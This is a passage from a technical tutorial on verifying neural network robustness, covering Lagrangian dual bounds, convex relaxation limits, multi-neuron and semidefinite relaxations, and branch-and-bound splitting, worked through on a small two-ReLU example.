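At t = 0, there is no penalty for breaking the equations, so both neurons take z = 2 and the bound is 4, the same as the interval bound. As t rises, the penalty for a large z grows at each neuron. The bound falls until t reaches 0.5, then rises because z = −2 can now give a larger value at a neuron than z = 2. At t = 1, the bound is looser than the interval bound but still valid.

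Unequal multipliers can't improve on the bound of 3. Reversing the sign of x2 swaps the two neurons and changes nothing else, so the multipliers (−s, −t) and (−t, −s) give the same bound. The bound is a convex function of the multipliers, so the average of the two pairs, which has equal entries, gives a bound at least as good.

The best dual bound on the violation is therefore 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the claim f ≤ 2.5 is true but unproved. A verifier should return "unknown" here. The teaching implementation by Liu and colleagues returns "violated" whenever the best dual bound is positive, so it would report this true claim as false.

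The result changes if an attacker may alter only one of the two inputs. Then z1 and z2 both lie between −1 and 1, each neuron contributes max(t, 1 − t), and the input still contributes 2t. For any t from 0 to 0.5, the bound is 2. This bound is exact and proves the claim.

### Searching for better multipliers

For fixed values of z and a, the relaxed objective is linear in the multipliers. The bound is the maximum of many such linear functions, so it is convex, and any local minimum is also a global minimum. The multipliers are unconstrained, and there are at most two per neuron. Dvijotham and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that the bound is valid and convex.

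The bound has kinks, as at t = 0.5 in the example, where it has no single slope. A subgradient method handles this by using the slope of any one of the linear functions that attain the maximum. That slope is easy to compute. For each multiplier, it is the amount by which the maximising values break the corresponding equation: zₖ − Wₖaₖ − bₖ for μₖ, and aₖ₊₁ − h(zₖ) for λₖ. The whole procedure is a short loop:

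1. Compute limits for every neuron, for instance by interval arithmetic.
2. Set all free multipliers to zero.
3. Solve the small problems, add up their maxima, and keep the result if it is the lowest bound so far.
4. If the bound is zero or less, stop, because the property is proved.
5. Subtract from each multiplier a small step times the amount by which its equation fails, and return to step 3.

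In the example, the loop starts at t = 0 with a bound of 4. Both neurons take z = 2. The input's coefficients are all zero, so every input is a maximiser; suppose the code picks (0, 0). Each affine equation then fails by 2, and a step size of 0.2 moves t to 0.4, where the bound is 3.2. Now the maximiser is (1, 0) and each equation fails by 1, so the same step size moves t to 0.6, and the bound rises to 3.6. The neurons switch to z = −2, each equation fails by −3, and a smaller step size of 0.05 brings t back to 0.45 and the bound down to 3.1. Because an update can raise the bound, step 3 keeps the lowest one found.

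A user can stop this loop after any pass and still have a valid bound, because the dual method minimises over the multipliers and approaches its optimum from above. Stopping early can only make the bound looser. However, a linear program solver that maximises over the neurons' values approaches the optimum from below, so an unfinished run may return a number smaller than the true maximum violation.

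One pass needs about as much arithmetic as running the network forwards once and backwards once, since most of it is multiplication by each Wₖ and each Wₖᵀ. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, ran the method on graphics processors, which can compute the bounds for all the neurons in a layer at once. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each variable. In one experiment they lowered the step size evenly from 0.01 to 0.0001, which worked better than keeping it constant. Their own dual, covered in the next section, gives tighter bounds in the same time.

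### Tightening the limits on hidden neurons

The dual method can also narrow the limits l and u. As in CROWN, the verifier treats hidden neurons as outputs, but here it runs the same loop to bound each neuron's largest and smallest values. It can stop each run early as well.

Suppose another ReLU in the example takes f − 3.5 as its input. Interval bounds give 0 ≤ f ≤ 4, so this input lies between −3.5 and 0.5, and the neuron is unstable. The dual bound f ≤ 3 lowers the upper limit to −0.5, so the neuron is inactive and the verifier can treat it exactly.

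Verifiers use duality to tighten the limits on hidden neurons, even though two runs per neuron take a lot of computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does this after a verifier has split a problem into cases. Each split adds a linear constraint, and the method recomputes a hidden neuron's limit by minimising a dual objective over that constraint's multiplier. In the paper's worked example, the best multiplier is 5, which lowers one neuron's upper limit to −3, so the neuron is inactive.

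### What the best dual bound equals

The dual bound of 3 on the example is also the optimum of Ehlers's linear program. Theorem 2 of Dvijotham and colleagues shows that, for ReLU networks, the dual problem is equivalent to the dual of that linear program. With the same limits l and u, the best multipliers therefore give exactly the linear program's bound.

For each neuron, the dual method maximises μz − λa over the points (z, a) on the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex region that contains the set. For an unstable ReLU, that region is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which are the three points the method checks. Its bound is therefore as loose as if it had maximised over the whole triangle.

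The formal proof starts from the linear program and assigns each unstable neuron one multiplier for the triangle's lower edges and another for its upper edge. Outside the neuron's own term, these two multipliers appear only through their difference, which corresponds to λ. For a given difference, the best pair gives max(0, μl, (μ − λ)u), the same expression as before.

At t = 0.5, each neuron has two equally good choices: z = −2 with output 0, and z = 2 with output 2. A mixture of one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second has z = 1 and output 1.5. The input (1, 0) gives both neurons z = 1, so the mixture satisfies the affine equations. It is also the linear program's solution from the previous section.

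The backward passes of CROWN and α-CROWN are particular choices of multipliers, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. When a backward pass reaches a layer, −λ is the weight on each neuron's output. The pass multiplies this weight by the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line to get −μ. In the example, both weights are 1 and both upper lines have slope ½, so CROWN uses μ = (−½, −½), the best multipliers, without any search. For the earlier function g, which subtracts the second ReLU instead of adding it, the second multiplier is the slope α of the lower line, so α-CROWN's search over slopes is a search over multipliers. The dual formulation also allows multipliers that no backward pass would produce, since it doesn't require λ in one layer to equal Wᵀμ from the next.

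Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the one from the smallest convex region around each activation function. This holds even though the dual method works with the real sigmoid, while other methods first replace it with a convex region. Their theorem covers sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max pooling over windows that don't overlap, and Theorem 2 is the special case for ReLUs. For a sigmoid whose input limits have opposite signs, the smallest region has partly curved edges, so this bound is at least as tight as any that uses one straight line above the curve and one below, though it still treats each neuron separately.

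### Guarantees for small radii

Theorem 2 identifies the bound but doesn't tell a user how far it is from the true maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues also looked for cases in which a verifier can know the quality of its answer in advance. Both of their results assume a network with a single hidden layer and a linear output, an ℓ2 perturbation set of radius ε, and a smooth activation function such as tanh or sigmoid. ReLU doesn't qualify, because its slope jumps at zero. Apart from a constant, the violation is then

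F(x) = Σ cᵢh(Wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ holds the weights of hidden neuron i, and cᵢ combines its output weights with the specification.

Theorem 3 concerns an algorithm that starts by computing the gradient of F at the nominal input and moving a distance ε from there in the gradient's direction. It then repeatedly computes the gradient at the current point, returns to the nominal input, and moves a distance ε in the new direction. Let ν be the length of the gradient at the nominal input, and let L be a limit, derived from the weights and the activation function, on how fast the gradient can change. If ε is less than ν/(2L), the algorithm converges to the global maximum, and the paper's bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of εL/(ν − εL) at each step. At half the permitted radius, this factor is one third. The guarantee works because the gradient can't turn far within a small ball.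 If the gradient at the nominal input is zero, the permitted radius is zero and the guarantee fails.

If we replace the ReLUs in the example with tanh, the network meets the assumptions. At (0, 0) the gradient is (2, 0), so ν = 2. The slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most 0.77, which gives L = 1.54 and a permitted radius of 0.65. For ε = 0.6, the first step goes to (0.6, 0). The gradient there still points along x1, so the algorithm has already converged, and the exact maximum is 2·tanh(0.6), or about 1.07.

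Theorem 4 covers larger radii, at the price of a small error. It replaces each activation function with its second-order Taylor approximation at the nominal input, which makes F a quadratic function. Maximising a quadratic function over a ball is a classic problem, the trust region problem, and efficient methods solve it exactly even when the function isn't concave. The result differs from the true maximum by at most κε³, where

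κ = (1/6)·Σ ηᵢ|cᵢ|‖Wᵢ‖³

and ηᵢ is the largest absolute value of the activation function's third derivative. Adding κε³ to the result therefore gives a valid upper bound. In the tanh example, κ is about 1.9. At ε = 0.1, the quadratic's maximum is 0.2, the error is at most 0.002, and the true maximum is 0.199. At ε = 0.6 the error could be as large as 0.41, so the guarantee is much weaker. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and exclude most practical situations.

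### Experiments on image classifiers

The main experiments measured the adversarial error rate, the share of test images that have an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ radius. The dual bound gives an upper limit on this rate, and an attack gives a lower limit. Theorem 2 had already shown what the method gives on ReLU networks, so the comparisons with earlier work used tanh and sigmoid networks trained on MNIST. The earlier bound used semidefinite programming, which the next section explains, and applied only to networks with one hidden layer.

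Each method had 300 seconds for each rival class of each image, or up to 45 minutes per image with nine rival classes. The semidefinite solver needed only one run for each pair of classes, regardless of the image, so its running time was spread over all the images.

For changes of up to 2 pixel units, where a unit is one of the 255 steps between black and white, the upper bound from the dual method nearly matched the lower bound from the attack. The semidefinite bound was informative only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. A radius of 2 pixel units is about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, much smaller than the 0.1 (about 26 pixel units) that work on certified training at the time used on MNIST.

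A second set of experiments used multi-layer networks trained on attacked images. For CIFAR-10, Dvijotham and colleagues obtained what were, to their knowledge, the first non-trivial verified bounds. The network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each, and they describe its quality as "rather poor". Because it was a ReLU network, the dual bound could be no tighter than the bound from a linear program with the same limits, so a tighter relaxation can't explain the advance.

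They also concede that other groups had certified larger radii, including 0.1 on MNIST, by training networks so that a particular bound would be tight. They reply that those results depend on the training procedure, while the dual method can verify any network, however it was trained. This is an advantage for someone who has to check an existing network. It matters less to someone who can choose the training method, for whom the larger certified radii favoured training for a tight bound.

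### Two more complex specifications

Two further experiments tested properties that involve more than one prediction. The first used the histories of 10,000 software repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each day, a network predicted whether a repository would reach more than 40 commits (recorded changes) within 250 days. Its inputs included the share of time left and the progress towards 40 commits. An attacker could alter the inputs by up to 3% at every time step, and the aim was to limit how often the prediction could switch between yes and no.

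For each day, the verifier used the dual bound to find which answers it could not rule out. A dynamic program then chose one of the remaining answers for each day to maximize the number of switches. Suppose the verifier cannot rule out either answer on days one and three, but proves that the answer is yes on day two and no on day four. The sequence no, yes, no, no has two switches, and no allowed sequence has more. This maximum is a safe upper limit because the remaining answers include every answer an attacker could cause. Across 100 repositories that the network had not seen in training, the early predictions were the easiest to change, since the network had little information at that stage.

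The second experiment gave the network two handwritten digits and tested how far an attacker, with a total budget ε to divide between the two images, could push the sum of its answers from the true sum. The paper does not describe its encoding, but one sound approach is to find, for each image and each wrong label, the largest radius at which the dual bound still rules that label out. An attack that produces a given pair of wrong labels must exceed both radii, so any pair whose radii add up to ε or more is impossible. The largest error among the remaining pairs is then a valid upper limit on the error. On a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, trained on attacked images, the verified limits were close to the largest errors that the attack could cause.

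## Tighter relaxations and faster dual solvers

Finding good dual multipliers can take hundreds of passes through a network, and for ReLU networks even the best ones give no better bound than Ehlers's linear program. On the two-ReLU example, the bound stays at 3 although the true maximum is 2. Other methods reach similar bounds with less computation or use tighter relaxations to get lower ones.

### A dual bound from one backward pass

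Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, take the dual of the linear program instead of the exact problem. This dual has one multiplier for each affine equation and three for each unstable neuron, one per edge of the triangle. Only the upper edge matters when a neuron's output has a positive weight, and only the two lower edges matter when the weight is negative. Wong and Kolter can therefore eliminate the multipliers, leaving one number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which divides a negative weight between the two lower edges.

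The rest is the same computation as CROWN's backward pass, with α as the slope of the lower line. Let ν hold the weights that the pass puts on the pre-activation values, and w those that it puts on the network's inputs. The upper bound for an ℓ∞ set is then

w·x_nom + ε‖w‖₁ + Σ ν·b + Σ |l|·max(ν, 0)

The first sum covers the biases of every layer, and the second covers the unstable neurons. On the example, the bound is again 3.

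Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), the slope Fast-Lin also uses, which makes the whole pass linear. For g, the difference of the two ReLUs, this gives α = ½ and a bound of 2, which is exact. CROWN's adaptive slope gave a bound of 3.

Unlike the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, this one allows only multipliers that a backward pass can produce. This restriction can loosen the bound when the limits l and u come from a tighter method. Suppose a third ReLU takes f − 1 as its input, and another verifier has proved that this input lies between −1 and 1. The unconstrained dual bounds the output by 1 when its free multipliers are zero. The backward pass has to use the triangle's upper edge, which is f/2 here. It can only show that f ≤ 3, so its bound is 1.5.

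Wong and Kolter use the same procedure to compute bounds on the hidden neurons, layer by layer. This step requires a pass for every input dimension and every unstable neuron, and they call it the part of their method that scales worst. They tested the method's tightness on a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. At a radius of 0.05, one output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, and their relaxation followed the true set of outputs closely. Bounding each layer separately gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. At larger radii, more neurons became unstable and the relaxation was much looser.

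### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues asked how much such methods could improve with better slopes and solvers. Their framework covers methods that relax each activation function separately over an interval, including interval arithmetic, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and both duals. They proved that the dual bound can be no tighter than the bound from the smallest convex region around each activation function, and this limit applies to all of these methods. For ReLUs, the limit is given by the triangle linear program with the best pre-activation bounds that the same relaxation can provide. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

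To measure the limit's effect, they computed it. For each image, they solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, starting from the first layer, and then one for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The attack gives a lower bound on the share of images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify. The last two columns give upper bounds, and the exact verifier gives both bounds when it reaches its one-hour time limit.

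| Training | Radius | Attack | Exact verifier | Best linear program | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To tighten Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the third row, the exact verifier showed that the true error is at most 34.4%, but the linear program's upper bound was 61.6%. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27 percentage points of the gap, which a stronger attack could not close. For the network trained to tighten the bound, the linear program's bound was within 3 points of the exact answer.

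A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack found adversarial examples at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, and on CIFAR-10 at 1.5 to 2 times. These figures come from only ten images per dataset because the experiment required so much computation, and part of the gap may arise because the attack can miss closer adversarial examples.

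Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier need not prevent certified training, since even interval arithmetic can certify networks trained to be verified with it. To overcome the barrier on an existing network, a verifier has to use information that is lost when each neuron is relaxed separately with a triangle, such as the fact that neurons share inputs.

### Relaxing a neuron over its inputs

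The triangle describes how a neuron's output depends on its pre-activation value. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe instead how it depends on all the neuron's inputs, and find the smallest convex region around that graph when the inputs lie in a box. For the first ReLU in the example, this gives two upper limits:

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x1

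ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

The second inequality holds because 1 + x2 is never negative and x1 is at most 1. The triangle's upper edge, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of the two right-hand sides, so it is never tighter than the smaller of them. At the point (1, −1), the triangle allows an output of 1, while the second inequality allows only 0, the true value.

In the same way, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives

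f ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2

This bound is exact, and it proves the claim f ≤ 2.5.

For a neuron with positive weights w and inputs between L and U, let I be a set of inputs. Let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation value when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and all others are at their upper limits. If ℓ(I) is at least zero but becomes negative when another input h joins the set, then

a ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h)

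where the sum runs over the inputs in I. For an input with a negative weight, L and U change places. Taking I = {x2} and h = x1 in the example gives ℓ(I) = 0 and the limit 1 + x2.

A neuron with 20 inputs can have more than 1.8 million such inequalities, but a verifier needs only the one that its current solution violates most. To find it, the verifier sorts the inputs by their relative position between their limits, lowest first, and adds them to I in that order, stopping before the first input, h, that would make ℓ(I) negative.

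Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. FastC2V runs a DeepPoly backward pass, reconstructs the neuron values that attain the bound, replaces upper lines with the inequalities those values violate, and runs the pass again. OptC2V adds the inequalities to the linear program in three rounds. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 MNIST test images each method certified and the average time per image. The table also includes kPoly, an earlier verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons together.

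| Method | 6×100 network, radius 0.026 | 9×200 network, radius 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) |
| Triangle linear program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 |
| Images that withstood an attack | 842 | 911 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks tested, in much less time. On those six, adding a few well-chosen inequalities was therefore more effective than solving the looser triangle relaxation exactly. But on each of two of the networks, hundreds of images were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

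### Relaxing several neurons together

A joint relaxation accounts for which combinations of neuron values can occur. In the example, the pair (z1, z2) lies in the diamond that the zonotope described. The relaxation here is the smallest convex region that contains every point of the diamond together with its two ReLU outputs. The largest value of f over this region equals the true maximum of f, so the relaxation gives f ≤ 2.

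The improvement depends on restricting the pair to the diamond. If the verifier only has the limits −2 and 2 for each neuron, the pair can be anywhere in a square. The joint region is then no smaller than the one given by the two separate triangles, and the bound is 3 again.

The computation needed for joint regions also grows quickly with the number of neurons, because k ReLUs can have 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons. Verifiers therefore work with small groups, and even then they take much longer than when they treat neurons separately. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* proposes using a heuristic to choose a small subset of neurons and computing joint bounds only for those.

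### Lagrangian decomposition

Reformulating the dual can also make it easier to solve without changing its optimal value. Bunel and colleagues give every pre-activation value two copies. The first is the output of the preceding affine layer, and the second passes through the ReLU and into the next affine layer. The copies should be equal, and a multiplier weights any difference between them in the objective. This leaves one multiplier per neuron instead of two.

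In the notation of Dvijotham and colleagues, the method keeps μ and sets λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀμₖ. Bunel and colleagues prove that for the same μ, no other choice of λ gives a tighter bound on a ReLU network. The original dual maximises over a neuron's input z and its output a separately, so a may differ from ReLU(z). The decomposition computes the maximum with a = ReLU(z), which is at most the sum of the two separate maxima.

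The best bound on f is still 3, so the benefit is speed. Bunel and colleagues solved the new dual with subgradient steps and also with a proximal method, which adds a quadratic penalty on the difference between the copies and has a formula for the best step size. They compared the solvers inside a verifier that splits problems into cases, with a limit of one hour per property. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, the original dual took 509 seconds on average and left 9.6% of the properties unresolved. The proximal method took 385 seconds and left 6.8%. Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, took 3,007 seconds and left 54%. Gurobi ran on one CPU and the dual solvers ran on a graphics processor, so the hardware explains part of that difference.

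*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) introduced ZonoDual, which combines the decomposition with a tighter relaxation. Earlier duals limit the hidden values of each layer to a box, while ZonoDual limits them to a zonotope, which in the example is the diamond. With all multipliers at zero, the largest value of ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) is 4 over the box but 2 over the diamond, so ZonoDual's bound is exact before any search.

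Maximising over a wide layer's zonotope is NP-hard, so Jordan and colleagues divide the neurons into pairs. Each pair's zonotope is a polygon, and the maximum is at a corner, where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. Once the search has found good multipliers, they merge pairs in the last layers into larger groups and bound those with a mixed-integer solver. This last step can be slow, but the verifier needs to run it only once.

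They report the share of MNIST images certified on several networks and take the figures for CROWN, PRIMA and β-CROWN from an earlier paper. PRIMA relaxes groups of neurons together, and β-CROWN splits the problem into cases.

| Method | 5×100 network, radius 0.026 | Small convolutional network, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 16.0% (1 s) | 15.8% (3 s) |
| Lagrangian decomposition with boxes | 19.8% (7 s) | 16.6% (6 s) |
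| ZonoDual | 28.5% (24 s) | 52.6% (38 s) |
| PRIMA | 51.0% (159 s) | 59.8% (42 s) |
| β-CROWN | 69.9% (102 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

Zonotopes helped far more on the convolutional network than on the fully connected one, but β-CROWN certified the most images on both and took less time than PRIMA. Splitting the problem into small cases and computing a fast bound for each can be a better use of computation than computing one slow bound on the whole problem.

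### Semidefinite bounds

A different way to connect neurons is to keep track of the products of their values. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, write the ReLU as three conditions:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0

The last condition makes a equal to 0 or z, and the first two make it the larger of the two. The limits on an input, l ≤ x ≤ u, can also be written as a quadratic condition, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0.

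The relaxation treats every product of two values as a separate variable and collects these variables in a matrix P, with a row and a column for the constant 1, each input and each ReLU output. In a real network, each entry of P is the product of two numbers from the same list. The relaxation instead requires only that P be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the listed values, when computed from the entries of P, can't be negative. The problem is then a semidefinite program, which is convex.

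On the example this relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is enough to prove f ≤ 2.5. The bound can be checked by hand. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

f = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2

Since z1² + z2² = 2x1² + 2x2² ≤ 4, we have |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2√2, and therefore f ≤ 1 + √2. Separate triangles can't use this argument because it combines the squares of both neurons.

Raghunathan and colleagues use the same pair of neurons to show the semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear program, although the triangle is tighter for a single ReLU. For networks with random weights, they prove that the semidefinite bound improves on the linear one by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension. They also obtained the first non-trivial certificates at a radius of 0.1 for a moderately sized MNIST network trained on attacked images, where earlier work had reached about 0.05. An exact mixed-integer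 verifier did the same at about the same time. On networks trained to tighten some other relaxation, the semidefinite bound was tighter than even the bound used in training.

The main obstacle is the size of P, which grows with the square of the number of neurons and reaches about 100 million entries for 10,000 neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) avoids storing P by applying a first-order method, which uses only gradients, to the dual problem. The main step is to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the multipliers and the network's weights. An iterative method can do this by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, computing each product with passes through the network. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) continues the work on scaling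 and is aimed at large datasets with many classes.

### What convex relaxations cannot express

On a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, such as the example, relaxing all the neurons of the layer together gives the exact answer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this fails for deeper networks. Their counterexample has the same input box, −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1, and a first layer with two ReLUs:

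u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

The next layer computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, and the task is to minimize it. When u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is at most 1. When one is zero, the other can be as large as 2. The true minimum is therefore 1. But any convex region that contains all the reachable points, including (2, 0) and (0, 2), also contains the midpoint of those two, (1, 1), where the output is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't remove that point later, however many neurons it treats together.

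Mao and colleagues show that such errors can be arbitrarily large. The result also holds for relaxations that span any fixed number of layers, and for sigmoid and tanh networks. They also prove that rewriting the network can remove the error, since adding a polynomial number of ReLUs can give a network that computes the same function and for which a joint relaxation is exact. Rewriting doesn't always make separate triangles exact, because they can't exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs.

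The other remedy is to split the input region into convex pieces and bound each one separately. In the counterexample, it is enough to split on whether each of the two first-layer ReLUs is active. The reachable points (u1, u2) form a triangle if both are active, a line segment if only one is, and a single point if neither is. These sets are all convex, so the midpoint (1, 1) is no longer included, and the smallest of the four minima is exactly 1.

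## Splitting into cases to reach an exact answer

Splitting into cases also settles the claim f ≤ 2.5 for the two-ReLU network, which separate triangles could not prove. A verifier that keeps splitting until it has settled every case is complete, even if its bound on each case is loose. This method is called branch and bound, and the leading complete verifiers all use some form of it.

### Branch and bound

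The verifier starts with the whole perturbation set as its only case and repeats four steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on the violation over an open case.
2. If the bound is zero or less, close the case.
3. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample. If there is one, stop, because the property is false.
4. If the search finds nothing, split the case in two and add both parts to the list of open cases.

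When no open cases remain, the property is proved.

The most common split is on the sign of an unstable neuron's input z. The neuron is then inactive in one part and active in the other, so neither part needs a triangle for it. On the example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), triangle bounds give this tree of cases:

| Case | f in this case | Bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) | 3 | Split on x1 + x2 |
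| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 | Close |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) | 3 | Split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | Close |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | Close |

In the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the bound stays at 3 because of the point (1, 1). There x1 + x2 is 2, and the triangle relaxation of the other ReLU allows an output of 1 although the input is 0. After the second split, the three closed cases, or leaves, cover the whole box, so f never exceeds 2 and the claim is true. Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but three leaves are enough because the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 closes without a split on the other ReLU.

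For ReLU networks, the process always ends. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear within each case, and a linear program finds the exact maximum. If that maximum is positive, the input that attains it is a real counterexample.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Each further split can double the number of cases. Suppose a network contains k copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, and adds their outputs. The true maximum is 2k and the triangle bound is 3k. To prove that the total is at most 2k + 0.5, the verifier must lower every copy's bound to 2 in every leaf, because a single copy left at 3 raises the total bound to 2k + 1. One copy needs three leaves, so k copies need 3^k. Ten copies need 59,049 leaves, and twenty copies, which have only 40 ReLUs in total, need about 3.5 billion.

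A person would notice that the copies here are independent and would bound each one separately, which takes only 3k leaves. The layers of a trained network usually mix all the neurons, so this shortcut is rarely available. A verifier can instead reduce the number of leaves with tighter bounds, which close cases earlier, or with better choices of where to split. Both take extra computation for each case.

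### SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Early complete verifiers adapted general-purpose solvers, such as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for a particular kind of mathematics. For a ReLU network, the search chooses whether each neuron is active, and the procedure handles the resulting linear inequalities. The solver looks for an input that violates the specification, so a result of "unsatisfiable" means that the network meets it.

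Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It lets some ReLU equations be violated temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a neuron only when repeated repairs fail. Marabou is its successor. NeuralSAT, a newer verifier, also uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of active and inactive neurons leads to a contradiction, the solver records a rule that excludes that combination and need not examine it again elsewhere in the tree.

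The progress since Reluplex is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each.

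A mixed-integer program expresses the same choices with a variable δ for each unstable neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ uδ

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, these constraints force a = 0, and if δ = 1, they force a = z. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle. The solver therefore starts from Ehlers's linear program and splits on variables with fractional values. In the example, the relaxed solution at (1, 0) has δ = ¾ for both neurons. Setting one neuron's δ to 0 and then to 1 produces the first split in the tree above.

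The verifier α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN with branch and bound. Its developers still use mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with tight pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN.

### Splitting the input

A verifier can also divide the perturbation set. In the example, halving the range of x1 gives a triangle bound of 4/3 for the part with x1 ≤ 0 and 8/3 for the part with x1 ≥ 0. Halving the range of x2 in the second part lowers the bound to 2.5 in both quarters, which is just low enough to prove the claim, using three boxes in total. If the verifier halves the range of x2 first, it needs four boxes.

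Smaller boxes bring the bound closer to 2 but never exactly to 2. A box with sides of length s at the corner (1, 1) has a bound of 2 + s/2, because the line x1 = x2, where the second ReLU changes from inactive to active, runs through the box. Neuron splitting cuts exactly along that line, which gives a bound of exactly 2.

Input splitting works well when few inputs can vary, because halving every range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs but 2^784 for an MNIST image. The network itself can be large. One problem set in the 2025 competition had image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and three tools solved all 21 problems. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

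For ℓ0 sets, a verifier can split on which pixels change. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10^12 different sets of five pixels, far too many to check one by one. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses cases that each list some pixels and limit the number of changes outside them. Suppose an attacker may change two of three pixels, whose changes can raise a linear bound by 5, 4 and 1. The bound can then rise by up to 9, but by at most 6 in the case that includes the weakest pixel. If a case lists every changed pixel and the bound still doesn't prove robustness, a mixed-integer solver decides the case.

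With five changed pixels, this method verified 87.2% of the test problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier.

### Lagrange multipliers for the splits

Verifiers that run on graphics processors use backward passes instead of linear programs and bound many cases at once. But Akinwande and colleagues point out that splitting on a neuron may not tighten these bounds directly. The backward pass replaces the split neuron's triangle relaxation with an exact line, but its last step still maximises over the whole perturbation set, including inputs the split has excluded.

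The function g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) shows the problem. In the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the second ReLU equals its input, and the first gets its upper line:

g ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − (x1 − x2) = −½·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1

The largest value of this expression over the box is 3, at (−1, 1). This point is outside this case, since x1 − x2 is −2 there. α-CROWN gave a bound of 2 for the whole box, so the split made the bound worse.

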